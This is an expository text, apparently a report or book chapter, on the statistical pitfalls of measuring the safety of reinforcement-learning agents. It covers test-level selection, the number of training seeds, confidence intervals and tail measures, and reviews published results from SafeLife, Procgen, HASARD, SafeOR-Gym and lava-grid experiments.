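The drawback of a fixed set is that developers can select for it, even unintentionally. Suppose a team tries ten variants of a safety method, all with a true unsafe rate of 10%, and runs one agent from each for one episode on the same 100 levels. With the interaction and episode components from the earlier example, and ignoring differences between training runs, the lowest measured rate among the ten would be about 6.3% on average. On 100 new levels, the same agent would average 10%, because its lower rate came from happening to suit the original levels and from lucky episodes.

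Reporting only the best of several attempts also inflates a score. PyTorchRL's *Unity 3D Obstacle Tower Environment* reports an average of 23.6 floors on the five test towers, against 19.4 for the competition's winner, but 23.6 is the best of five attempts. If the average score varies between attempts with a standard deviation of two floors, the best of five will typically be about 2.3 floors above the agent's usual score. PyTorchRL also reports scores consistently above 19.4, so its agent may well be better than the winner, but 23.6 overstates its usual performance.

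### Fresh draws and sealed sets

Drawing new levels for every test prevents developers from tuning an agent to particular levels. Results are correct on average across the levels the generator can produce, but each result is noisier because an agent tested in March may face easier levels than one tested in June. When an evaluator compares several agents at once, a good compromise is to draw one new set of levels and test every agent on it.

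For the final comparison, Reveron-Fonseca tested two networks on a sealed set of 64 new maps, chosen without running any agent on them. The software kept the set locked until the analysis plan was final. One network had a memory, while the other had none but received the current time step as an input. The network with memory led by 4.9 points on the original test maps and by 3.3 on the sealed maps. Both leads were well below the 15 points that the plan required, so the conclusion did not change. A sealed set protects against tuning only once, because developers can start tuning to it as soon as they see the results.

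Testing agents on the levels they trained on is a more serious problem. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* tested attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve another, automatically generated goal. For each SafeLife task, the researchers generally drew four sets of eight levels and trained agents with five seeds on each set. On a task with spawners, the penalized agents caused 39% as many side effects as ordinary PPO agents. Drawing several sets makes it less likely that the result came from one lucky set, but the researchers measured side effects on the training levels. In a separate experiment on an easier task, they trained agents with a new level for every episode. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, though the penalized agents still caused fewer than the ordinary ones.

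### Averages over the worst levels

An average over all levels can hide a few very dangerous ones, so some evaluators instead report the average over the worst levels, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). *No Regrets* (2024) proposes CVaR as an alternative to hand-designed test levels, which are arbitrary and do not test an agent's robustness in the worst cases.

Using the same episodes to pick the worst quarter of levels and to calculate the agent's success rate on them biases that rate downward. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* reports a simulation of 2,000 levels, with four episodes per level and a 50% chance of success in every episode. The true success rate on the worst quarter is therefore also 0.5. But by chance, the agent will fail all four episodes in about 6% of levels and three out of four in another 25%. The worst quarter is drawn from these levels, so its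 measured success rate is 0.19.

The remedy is to choose the levels with one set of episodes and score them with another. *No Regrets* runs ten episodes on each of 10,000 solvable levels, finds the worst ones, and runs the agent on them again. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* splits the episodes into two passes, uses each pass to choose levels for the other, and averages the two scores. In the simulation, this gave 0.49. An evaluator who used the same episodes to pick an agent's "most dangerous" levels and to measure its unsafe rate on them would overestimate that rate in the same way.

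### Keshari's Procgen study

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) measures how test levels and action rules change a result. The generalization gap is an agent's average return (total reward per episode) on training levels minus its average return on held-out levels. Keshari argues that researchers should compare both returns with a random floor, the score of an agent that picks uniformly at random from all 15 actions on the same levels under the same protocol.

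Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 easy-mode levels in each of eight Procgen games. The encoder, the part of the network that processes the image, was either IMPALA, the usual choice for Procgen, or FPN, which combines features at several scales. Keshari used three training seeds for each encoder in each game, for a total of 48 agents, and trained each for 8 million steps. Keshari also trained agents for 25 million steps in three of the games, with three to nine seeds per encoder.

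The held-out set contained 100 levels. For each agent, Keshari made three seeded draws of 128 episodes each from this set, and did the same for the training levels. The agents played once with sampled actions and once greedily, always taking the most probable action. The random agent played the same three draws.

#### Three draws and a changing p-value

Unless the user sets a seed, Procgen selects the levels for a test differently each time. Even tests that use the same set of 100 levels can therefore differ. If each episode picks one of the 100 at random, 128 episodes will include only about 72 of them, some several times.

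Keshari compared agents with FPN and IMPALA encoders in Heist, a game in which the agent must unlock doors to reach a gem. After 25 million steps, with six agents per encoder, the average return on held-out levels was about 3.3 for the FPN agents and 2.7 for the IMPALA agents. An agent receives 10 for completing a level and nothing otherwise, so the FPN agents completed roughly 33% of those levels and the IMPALA agents 27%.

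The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two encoders were equally good. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if p is below 0.05. Testing the three draws separately gave p-values ranging from 0.028 to 0.27. The agents were the same each time, so whether a researcher reported a significant difference could have depended on which draw they used. Because the agents sampled their actions, some of this variation probably came from chance in the actions rather than in the levels.

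The difference between the encoders' generalization gaps was significant in every draw, with p at most 0.019. But both encoders' held-out returns were close to the random floor of 3.15, so Keshari considers the difference weak evidence about generalization.

Comparing agents with random play also affects how to interpret the results of longer training in Heist. Agents trained for 25 million steps had an average return of 6.94 on training levels, compared with 4.42 for agents trained for 8 million. On held-out levels, the average rose only from 2.88 to 3.00, which was still no better than random play. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the extra steps may not explain all of the change.

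#### Sampled and greedy actions

The action rule had a much larger effect than the draw of levels. The table gives average returns on held-out levels for five of the games after 8 million steps.

| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Greedy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
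| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |

In Miner, all six agents scored above the floor when they sampled their actions and below it when they acted greedily. An evaluator who used greedy actions would have concluded that these agents were worse than random, although the same networks scored five times the floor with sampling. In FruitBot, greedy actions gave the higher score, so no standard correction can convert scores from one rule to the other.

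Keshari suggests that a greedy agent can get stuck repeating a failing move, which random variation would eventually interrupt. Another possible explanation is that several of Procgen's 15 actions have the same effect. In Miner, three actions move the agent left, so left could be the most probable direction overall even though none of the three is the most probable single action. Keshari tested this by adding the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the move with the highest total. The Miner agents still scored below the floor, which makes getting stuck the more likely explanation, though the experiment did not isolate it.

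Duplicate actions also make an agent look more uncertain than it is. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions, and some researchers treat high entropy as a sign that training has not finished. In these agents, between 32% and 66% of the entropy came from spreading probability over actions with identical effects. Under Keshari's cut-offs, entropy was high enough to suggest unfinished training in six of the eight games, but agents in four of those six were clearly above the random floor when they sampled their actions.

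#### The audit of twelve codebases

Keshari also read the published evaluation code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven tested agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of agents trained with policy-gradient methods such as PPO. In nine, the evaluation code did not specify sampling explicitly but inherited it from a default or from the training code.

Six projects took their test results from episodes that ran alongside training and reported a running average. This average combines results from several versions of the agent as it learns, so it does not describe any single agent that someone could deploy. Keshari did not check whether these choices changed any published result, and does not claim that any published number is wrong.

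#### Limits of the study

The 8-million-step agents were weak, averaging 0.19 on held-out levels on a scale where Cobbe and colleagues set 0 at the score of an agent trained without seeing the game and 1 at approximately the maximum. Well-trained agents usually have more sharply peaked policies, which make sampled and greedy actions nearly the same, so the choice between them may matter less.

The study used one algorithm, eight of Procgen's 16 games and only the easy setting. Six agents per game were too few to settle whether the BossFight and BigFish agents scored above a random agent. A random agent is also a low standard, so beating it does not show that an agent is competent. Keshari wrote the analysis plan after seeing results from the first draw, and so does not call the study preregistered.

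### What this implies for unsafe rates

Keshari measured returns rather than harm, so applying the findings to unsafe rates is an inference. The inference is strongest for the level draws, because Heist's all-or-nothing reward makes its average return ten times its completion rate, and a completion rate has the same kind of sampling error as an unsafe rate. If the unsafe rates of two safety methods differed by about 7 percentage points in a test of similar size, the difference could also be significant with one draw of levels and not with another.

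The effect of changing the action rule from sampled to greedy is harder to predict. A greedy agent that gets stuck against a wall would cause no further damage, so its unsafe rate could fall even though its policy is no more careful. If it gets stuck beside a hazard and keeps walking into it, the rate would rise.

A random agent's score also has to be interpreted differently in a safety test. A competent agent should earn a higher return than a random agent, but it may also have a higher unsafe rate, because the random agent may rarely get far enough to meet a hazard. An agent that does nothing is often a more useful reference, because it shows how safe an agent can appear without doing any of the task.

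Wainwright and Eckersley measured this last problem directly by training SafeLife agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table shows the results for removing red patterns from levels that also contained spawners. Green life is fragile, and the yellow life that spawners create grows back.

| Penalty | Share of task completed | Damage to green life | Change to yellow life |
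|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The agent with the largest penalty is almost perfectly safe if judged only by green life, but it completed 1% of its task and ran out of time in every episode. The agent with a penalty of 0.5 did most of its task but changed nearly all the yellow life, because the penalty rewarded it for destroying whatever the spawners had created. Attainable utility preservation has a similar limit, since agents stopped moving entirely when the researchers made the penalty large enough.

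An incompetent agent can also look unsafe. In SafeLife's navigation task, where the agent only has to reach the exit, a penalty of 0.2 cut the share of completed levels from 64.0% to 3.4%, while damage to green life rose from 0.62 to 0.75. The penalized agents did this damage while moving around, usually without reaching the exit.

One response is to combine safety and performance in a single score. Weights & Biases gives this formula for SafeLife:

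score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

Here reward is the share of the available reward that the agent earned, length is the number of steps, and side effects is the share of patterns that the agent disrupted. The designers chose the weights so that a nearly perfect agent scores about 100 and an inactive one about zero. The formula gives about 23 for the agent without a penalty in the table and −1 for the nearly inactive one when applied to Wainwright and Eckersley's averages for green life, which may use a slightly different scale. When the task was to build patterns on boards without spawners, the agent without a penalty completed 48% of it and scored about −22, less than it would have scored by doing nothing. The ranking therefore depends on how much damage the designers think a completed task is worth.

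A trivial baseline is also useful in tests of language models. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads records of agents' behaviour and labels each one safe or unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that 52.7% of the benchmark's 571 records are unsafe. The F1 score combines the share of unsafe records a model finds with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 score of 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five real models, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The program's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe records and on unsafe records, is 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

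Evaluators can count an agent's safe choices separately from its failures to act. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 moments from real phone use at which the next tap could cause harm, such as paying for a subscription without asking the user. They classified each agent's next action as safe, unsafe or not useful, and based their main results on 684 of these moments. AutoGLM 9B and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the unsafe action at nearly the same rate, in 9.5% and 10.4% of cases. But Gemini took the safe action in 62.0% of cases and AutoGLM in 19.0%. In the other 71.5%, AutoGLM did nothing useful, for example by tapping somewhere irrelevant. Counting only safe and unsafe actions, Gemini's were safe 85.7% of the time and AutoGLM's 66.7%.

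## What a few training runs can show about a safety method

The same code can produce a careful agent with one training seed and a dangerous one with another, so a claim that a training method makes agents safer depends on how agents from different runs behave. The comparison of AutoGLM's and Gemini's phone use did not depend on other training runs, because it was about those two finished systems.

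Patterson and colleagues saw this with DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, in Cliff World, where the agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff. A small share of the agents learned to jump off the cliff immediately in every episode. Others got stuck in a corner and never found the goal. The researchers found similar rare but catastrophic failures in nearly every environment where they tested DQN.

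### Why the same code produces different agents

*Let's Play Again* (Clary, Tosch and colleagues, 2019) describes how unlucky initial weights or a few bad random moves early in training can leave an agent with a poor policy that it never improves on. Fixing the training seed does not remove this variation completely. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained 100 agents, then another 100 with the same seeds. The scores of the two sets were only weakly correlated, because calculations on graphics processors are not perfectly repeatable. Even if they were, a fixed seed would only reproduce one agent, which is little evidence about the others that the method could produce.

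A claim about one released agent does not involve other training runs, unless the developer trained several agents and released the one with the best test result. Clary and colleagues recommend testing that agent again, because its best score is partly luck.

### Evidence that researchers use too few runs

Concern about small numbers of runs grew in the late 2010s. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, by Henderson and colleagues, examined how results vary with random seeds, network design, settings and the implementation of the same algorithm. Clary and colleagues built on this work.

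Clary and colleagues trained ten agents with each of three algorithms on each of five Atari games, then had every agent play 100 games. The source of the variation in scores differed from case to case. In Seaquest, the ten agents trained with ACKTR had similar score distributions, so most of the variation was within each agent. In Space Invaders, the PPO agents' scores formed two clusters, but only when Clary and colleagues looked at all ten agents together. In Q\*bert, the agents trained with A2C had a mean score of 2,425, one of the scores they were least likely to get.

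Agarwal and colleagues measured how small numbers of runs affect published comparisons. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent gets only two to three hours of play to learn each game. Most earlier papers on it had used three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small sets of these runs to see what a smaller study might have reported.

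Papers on this benchmark usually report a median. They rescale scores so that 0 is a random agent and 1 is an average human, average the runs for each game, and take the median over the 26 games. Agarwal and colleagues found three problems with comparisons based on this figure:

- It varied so much with few runs that the algorithm DER may actually be better than OTR, although the published medians had the opposite order. A reliable median took about 50 to 100 runs.
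- It was biased, because the median of noisy averages tends to differ from the median of the true ones. For the algorithm SPR, going from five runs to 100 changed the expected median by 0.03, over a third of its 0.08 lead over a rival. An ordinary mean does not have this bias.
- Some papers had scored agents by a maximum instead of their final performance. CURL appeared to beat DER, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in CURL's way, it got far more than CURL's published result.

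They also compared SPR with a copy of its results that they had artificially improved. Using medians, they needed 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% one. When they made no change, two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20%.

For Procgen, Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed other researchers' results for six algorithms, with ten runs on each of the 16 games. They calculated the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a run of one algorithm beats a run of another on a randomly chosen game:

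P(X > Y) = (1/M) × Σ P(Xₘ > Yₘ)

Here M is the number of games, and Xₘ and Yₘ are the two algorithms' scores on game m. UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR, which it was supposed to improve on. Several other claimed improvements had probabilities of 50–70%. A probability of 60% can still reflect a real advantage, but it means the supposedly better algorithm loses two times in five. For a safety method, the equivalent figure is the chance that an agent trained with it has a lower unsafe rate than an agent trained without it.

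### Confidence intervals from 3, 5 and 10 runs

Suppose an evaluator trains five agents with one method and tests each on so many levels that its measured unsafe rate is practically exact. The rates are 2%, 3%, 4%, 6% and 10%, with a mean of 5%. The remaining uncertainty about the method comes from having trained only five agents.

#### The t-interval

The t-interval extends a multiple of the standard error to each side of the mean:

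mean ± t × s/√n

Here n is the number of runs and s is the standard deviation of their results, calculated with n − 1 in the denominator. For the five agents, s is 3.16 points and s/√5 is 1.41. The multiplier t is 2.776 for five runs, so the interval is 5% ± 3.9 points, or 1.1% to 8.9%.

The multiplier is larger than the usual 1.96 because the evaluator has to estimate the standard deviation from the same few runs. It is 4.303 for three runs and 2.262 for ten. With the same standard deviation, the margin would be ±7.9 points for three runs and ±2.3 for ten.

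The t-interval assumes that agents' rates follow a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If they do, the interval contains the method's true mean 95% of the time, even with three runs.

#### The percentile bootstrap

The percentile bootstrap computes an interval without assuming a bell shape. The evaluator draws five results from the original five with replacement, so the agent with a 10% rate might appear twice or not at all. The evaluator calculates the mean of this sample, repeats both steps perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the means as the ends of the interval. For the five agents, the interval is 2.8% to 7.6%.

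This interval is much narrower than the t-interval from the same data because it understates the uncertainty. Resampling makes the spread slightly too small, by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), and doesn't account for the uncertainty in that spread. The interval also cannot extend beyond the results of the safest and most dangerous agents in the sample.

With three runs, the 95% bootstrap interval goes from the lowest result to the highest. There are 27 equally likely ways to resample three results, and one of them picks the lowest result three times. That outcome has a probability of 3.7%, which is more than 2.5%, so the 2.5th percentile is the lowest result. Likewise, the 97.5th percentile is the highest. If agents' rates are symmetrical around the true mean, all three will fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

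#### The stratified bootstrap

Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified bootstrap for benchmarks with several tasks. The evaluator resamples the runs separately within each task, combines the results into one overall figure, and repeats the process. With ten runs on each of 26 games, the calculation uses 260 results instead of ten.

A check of the method on Atari 100k drew 10,000 small sets of runs from 200 runs of DER. Percentile intervals worked well with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three. This fits the shrinkage factor described above, which remains even when more tasks are used.

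The stratified bootstrap assumes that runs in different tasks are independent. If the same five agents do all the tasks, the evaluator should resample whole agents, because an agent that is dangerous in one task may be dangerous in every task. The bootstrap interval applies only to the tasks in the benchmark.

#### How often the intervals are right

The table gives the calculated share of 95% intervals that contain the true mean. The bell-curve figures for the bootstraps with five and ten runs are approximate, as are all those for the stratified bootstrap. In the last two rows, 80% of the agents the method produces have an unsafe rate of 2% and the other 20% have a rate of 40%. An interval that ends exactly at the true mean counts as containing it.

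| Interval | Agents' unsafe rates | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-interval | Bell curve | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Percentile bootstrap | Bell curve | 75% | 84% | 90% |
| Stratified bootstrap, many tasks | Bell curve | 89% | 92% | 94% |
| t-interval | One agent in five dangerous | 48% | 67% | 89% |
| Percentile bootstrap | One agent in five dangerous | 48% | 67% | 89% |

The last two rows are low mainly because a small sample may not include any dangerous agents. This happens 51% of the time with three runs, 33% with five and 11% with ten. Every agent in the sample then has a rate of 2%, so both formulas give an interval of zero width at 2%. The true mean is 9.6%, so the training method looks safer than it is. Neither formula can correct for a kind of agent that is missing from the sample, so an evaluator who sees no dangerous agents needs a different kind of bound.

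Patterson and colleagues found this problem in PuddleWorld, where about 5% of DQN agents did very badly. A sample of ten runs will include none of these agents about 60% of the time. In one such sample, four of the confidence intervals they tried missed the true mean. The Bernstein interval contained it but covered most of the possible values. Detecting a difference between DQN and another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs with Bernstein intervals and 30 with the percentile bootstrap.

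They judged that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in this case, which seems optimistic. If 5% of agents fail, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no failures, and a sample of 30 has a 21% chance.

#### What reliable intervals cost

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested bootstrap confidence intervals on eight algorithms in 14 simple environments. They ran each combination about 334,000 times to find its true performance, then simulated studies with 10 to 1,000 seeds. When every environment had equal weight, the intervals were reliable only with at least 50 to 100 seeds per combination. Even with 100 seeds, the intervals were on average 0.15 wide on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1.

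Agarwal and colleagues found ten runs sufficient, but their test differed from that of Jordan and colleagues in two ways. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once, which is harder than getting one right. They also estimated means, which include the worst runs and so are more sensitive to extreme results than the medians and interquartile means that Agarwal and colleagues used. An evaluator who wants to know a method's mean unsafe rate, including any rare dangerous agents, is closer to the situation Jordan and colleagues studied.

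Highly cited papers often use one, three or five random seeds, and Jordan and colleagues estimate that reliable confidence intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times more computing. According to Agarwal and colleagues, five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games already take over 1,000 days of GPU time under the standard protocol. Jordan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks alone cannot support strong claims about algorithms, and they recommend adding smaller, controlled experiments to investigate why an algorithm works.

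### The interquartile mean as a safety measure

Agarwal and colleagues recommend summarising scores with the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. It is less affected by outliers than the mean and has much narrower confidence intervals than the median.

The interquartile mean has these advantages because it ignores extreme results, which is a serious drawback in a safety test. Suppose eight of ten agents have an unsafe rate of 2% and two have a rate of 40%. The mean is 9.6%, but the interquartile mean is 2%, the same as if all ten had a rate of 2%. Up to about a quarter of a method's agents could be extremely dangerous without affecting the interquartile mean.

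Patterson and colleagues make the same objection using DQN. Removing the agents that jump off the cliff hides one of the algorithm's faults. They think the interquartile mean is most useful across collections of games, where a few trivial or nearly impossible games would otherwise dominate the average, and report that this was its original purpose. Jordan and colleagues also prefer measures that include the worst results when the aim is to find algorithms that work reliably.

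A developer who tests every agent before release can discard the dangerous ones, and so might tolerate a method that sometimes produces them. But the developer would still need to know that one agent in five will fail, which the interquartile mean does not show.

#### Performance profiles

Agarwal and colleagues do not rely on the interquartile mean alone. They also recommend performance profiles, which show the share of runs that score above each possible value:

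F(τ) = (number of runs with a score above τ)/(total number of runs)

A profile of unsafe rates for the ten agents would show all ten above 1%, two above 5%, and the same two still above 30%, which makes the two dangerous agents easy to see. But with so few runs, the profile is uncertain. If two of ten agents are dangerous, an exact 95% interval for the share of dangerous agents that the method produces is about 3% to 56%.

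Another of their measures, the optimality gap, is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target. A safety version would average the amount by which agents exceed a limit, counting any agent below the limit as zero so that it cannot offset one above it. With a limit of 5%, the eight safer agents count as zero and the other two exceed the limit by 35 points each, so the average excess is 7 points.

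#### The worst run and the tail

The simplest tail measure is the unsafe rate of the worst agent, here 40%. It depends heavily on the number of runs. If a fifth of a method's agents are dangerous, three runs will include at least one dangerous agent 49% of the time, and ten runs will include one 89% of the time. The same method will therefore tend to look safer when tested with three runs than with ten, so comparing two methods on this measure is fair only when both have the same number of runs.

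An evaluator can also average the worst fifth of agents, just as CVaR averages the worst levels, but with five runs the worst fifth is a single agent.

Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals for describing the range of agents that a method produces. With more runs, a confidence interval for the mean shrinks towards zero width, while a tolerance interval approaches the range that contains a chosen share of agents, such as 90%. Their example used 50 runs. With only five runs, the worst agent in the sample has a 41% chance of being among the most dangerous 10% that the method produces. Raising that chance to 95% takes 29 runs.

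### Published claims about safety methods

#### Side-effect penalties and SARL in SafeLife

The SafeLife experiments in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* generally used 20 agents per condition, five for each of the four sets of levels. That is many for this field, but agents trained on the same levels may behave similarly. If the intraclass correlation within a set were 0.5, the 20 agents would be only about as informative as seven independent ones. The large fall in side effects is still fairly strong evidence that the penalty works on the training levels, where the researchers measured it, but much weaker evidence that it works on new levels.

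In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) trained a "virtual safe agent" only to avoid side effects, while a second agent learned the task. They penalized the second agent when its action probabilities were far from the safe agent's. They then reused the safe agent on other tasks without retraining it.

The tests of SARL covered four types of SafeLife task, with 100 test levels that were not in the training set. SARL agents generally had similar side effects to agents trained with Wainwright and Eckersley's penalty, and did the tasks equally well or better. On the task of removing patterns from boards with spawners, the penalised agents caused very little damage but failed to do the task, while the SARL agents learned it.

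The graphs show standard errors, but the paper does not state how many training runs these cover. If they describe variation across 100 levels for one trained agent, they do not show how much the results would differ for another agent trained the same way.

Miret and colleagues tested the current agent every 100,000 steps and kept it if its episodes were shorter than those of the best agent so far. They apparently used the same 100 levels for this selection and for the final results, so episode length will look better than it would on new levels. Selecting for short episodes could raise or lower side effects, because a shorter episode leaves less time for damage but may also come from a more careless route.

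Showing that two methods are equally safe also requires a confidence interval for the difference that is narrow enough to exclude any gap that would matter. Overlapping error bars are not sufficient evidence, because with few runs the error bars of almost any two methods will overlap. The SARL results show that a safe agent trained on one task can guide an agent on another, but not how reliably.

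#### Cost budgets in HASARD

In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) introduced six environments based on the video game *Doom*, each with three difficulty settings. The agent might have to collect items without standing in lava, or shoot moving targets without hitting bystanders. Each episode starts from a random configuration. They trained each of six algorithms five times in every environment at every difficulty setting. The training curves have 95% confidence intervals, but the main table gives only average final rewards and costs.

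The default limit on average cost is 50 in three of the environments and 5 in the others. The algorithm PPOPID adjusts its penalty for unsafe actions as costs rise and fall. Nine of its 18 average costs are above these limits, by up to 5%, although the paper concludes that it consistently stays within them. At the easiest setting, for example, its average cost was 50.53 in the lava environment and 5.25 in one where the agent detonates barrels.

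Some averages below the limit are also too close to it to show that the method meets it. In the weapon-carrying environment, PPOPID's average cost at the easiest setting was 49.79. With five runs, a 95% t-interval would exclude the limit of 50 only if the standard deviation between agents were below 0.17. PPO, which ignores costs, averaged 109.30 there, so its violation would be clear even if its agents differed considerably.

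The five runs therefore support the conclusion that PPOPID keeps average costs close to the limit and that PPO does not, but they do not establish that PPOPID stays below the limit. An algorithm that steers its average cost towards a limit will tend to produce some agents on each side of it, so it would be useful to report the share of agents above the limit as well as the average.

A narrower comparison would leave time for more runs. One run takes about two hours, so the 540 runs in the main comparison take about 45 days on one machine. Training 50 agents with each of two algorithms in one environment would take about eight days.

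#### Repeated episodes in SafeOR-Gym

In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) tested eight algorithms on industrial planning problems, such as scheduling power stations or compressor maintenance. Most of these environments are deterministic, and each usually has one fixed case study, which amounts to testing on a single level. Each algorithm's evaluation result is an average over ten episodes. The training curves show a band of one standard deviation, which describes the spread of results and is not a confidence interval.

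The standard deviations in the evaluation were generally small in deterministic environments, which Ramanujam and colleagues interpret as a sign of consistent performance. But ten episodes by one agent in such an environment may be identical, as in the lava grid, and they do not show whether another agent trained with the same algorithm would be equally safe.

The maintenance problem gives a rough idea of how stable the results are, because its two versions differ only in whether machines can fail at random. The cost limit was 25. The TRPOLag algorithm had an average cost of 19.85 without random failures and 21.35 with them, and SACLag exceeded 11,000 in both versions. But CPO's average cost fell from 29.59 to 7.88 when random failures were added, so it met the limit only in the harder version, while OnCRPO's rose from 25.56 to 103.21.

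Random failures may explain some of these changes, but so could differences between training runs. The difference between TRPOLag and SACLag is so large and consistent that it probably comes from the algorithms. Whether CPO or OnCRPO can meet the limit is still uncertain, and training several more agents with each would help settle it.

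## Hazards missing from the levels used for training and testing

Training more agents reduces the error from differences between runs. It does not help if every agent trained on the same few levels and none of those levels contained a certain hazard, or if the generator seldom or never produces the situation that would reveal an agent's fault. In either case, all the runs err in the same direction, so averaging over more of them only makes a misleading figure look more precise.

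If a hazard appears in one out of 100 levels, the probability that a random training set of N levels contains no example of it is 0.99ᴺ, which is 78% for 25 levels and 13% for 200. An agent trained on 25 levels has therefore probably never encountered the hazard. If the hazard is missing from those levels, agents trained on them with different seeds won't encounter it either.

### Catastrophes in the lava grid

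Kenton and colleagues varied the number of training levels in the lava grid, up to 1,000. In one version the agent saw the whole grid, and in a harder version it had a 3 × 3 view and uncovered the map as it moved. They trained every agent until its performance on the training levels stopped improving, and averaged the results over nine training seeds.

The experiments compared ordinary DQN agents with several modified ones. One modified agent used an ensemble of nine networks, trained separately from different initial weights, and chose the move with the highest average estimate. In one test level, an agent using a single network would have walked into the lava, but the average of all nine favoured a safe move.

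Another modification was a danger classifier, or "blocker". During training, the software stored every pair of state and action with a label for whether a catastrophe followed, and a second network learned to predict the label. In testing, the blocker checked the agent's moves in order of preference and rejected any whose predicted danger was above a threshold, until it accepted one. If it rejected all of them, the episode ended.

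Most of the modified agents stepped on lava less often than ordinary DQN agents, even with very few training levels. But with more than 100 training levels, agents with a blocker solved fewer test levels than ordinary agents, possibly because the blocker ended episodes that would have gone well. Letting agents see the whole map helped them reach the goal but made little difference to how often they stepped on lava.

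### Delayed danger in CoinRun

The CoinRun experiment used a simplified game in which lava was the only obstacle. Kenton and colleagues trained five PPO agents on each of four sets of levels, containing 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. With 10 training levels, ensembles of all five agents fell into the lava slightly less often than single agents, but with more levels there was no clear difference. Agents trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to discourage memorising, did worse than the standard agents.

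This is weak evidence against them because there was only one ensemble of each kind. Kenton and colleagues also give a plausible reason why CoinRun is harder. In the lava grid, the catastrophe comes one step after the fatal move, whereas in CoinRun the agent lands in the lava several steps after it jumps and can't change course in mid-air. They report no blocker results for CoinRun but point out that a blocker only stops moves made immediately before the danger, so it would probably act too late there.

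They tested this explanation by trying to predict catastrophes from the five agents' estimates of future reward, using one episode on each of 1,000 test levels. Falls were much easier to predict one step ahead than ten. For agents trained on 10 levels, using the disagreement among the five estimates improved the one-step predictions. It helped less for predictions further ahead or for agents trained on more levels.

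A researcher would have recommended ensembles after testing them only in the lava grid, but not after testing them only in CoinRun. The experiments also used different learning algorithms and numbers of networks, so they do not prove that delayed danger explains the difference. But testing on more lava grids could not have shown whether ensembles help with delayed danger, because lava grids contain none.

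### How many training levels are enough

In the Procgen experiments by Cobbe and colleagues, agents trained on more levels generally earned higher returns on held-out levels. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their returns on training and held-out levels. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on each set of levels, with four seeds per set.

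In many games, return on the training levels also rose once the training set was large enough. This is unusual in machine learning, where a larger training set is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues think the variety of levels works as a curriculum, so what an agent learns in some levels helps it in others.

Agents trained on the recommended 500 hard-mode levels still overfitted heavily in most games. A safety method tested under this protocol is therefore tested on agents that have partly memorised their levels, and its effect could differ in agents trained on 10,000 levels. The number of levels needed also depends on network size, since larger networks did better on new levels after training on the same 500.

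Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, examine why the number matters. They use a mathematical limit on the generalization gap:

gap ≤ √(2D² × I/N)

Here N is the number of training levels and D is the width of the range of possible returns. The mutual information between the policy and the training levels, I, measures how closely the agent's behaviour is tied to those levels. If the mutual information stayed the same, four times as many levels would halve the limit.

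Garcin and colleagues estimated this information for agents trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game. From an agent's internal representation of a single image, a simple classifier could identify the agent's level 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Across games and training methods, agents whose representations contained more information about the level tended to have larger generalization gaps, with a correlation of 0.6.

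Training for longer on the same levels is no substitute for more levels, as Keshari found in Heist.

Test levels can also come from the training set without appearing to. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tests methods for reducing safety violations, partly in the driving simulator MetaDrive. The test seeds, 10000 to 10049, map into the pool of 10,000 training scenarios, although they look new. The driving results therefore describe scenarios the agents could have trained on, as stated in the caption to the results.

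### A coincidence in every training level

More levels help only if some of them contain what the agent has to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels, ten times the number that closed the generalization gap in Procgen. The agents still ran past the coin when it was moved, because it had been at the far right in every training level. Testing on another 100,000 levels from the same generator would not have revealed this failure.

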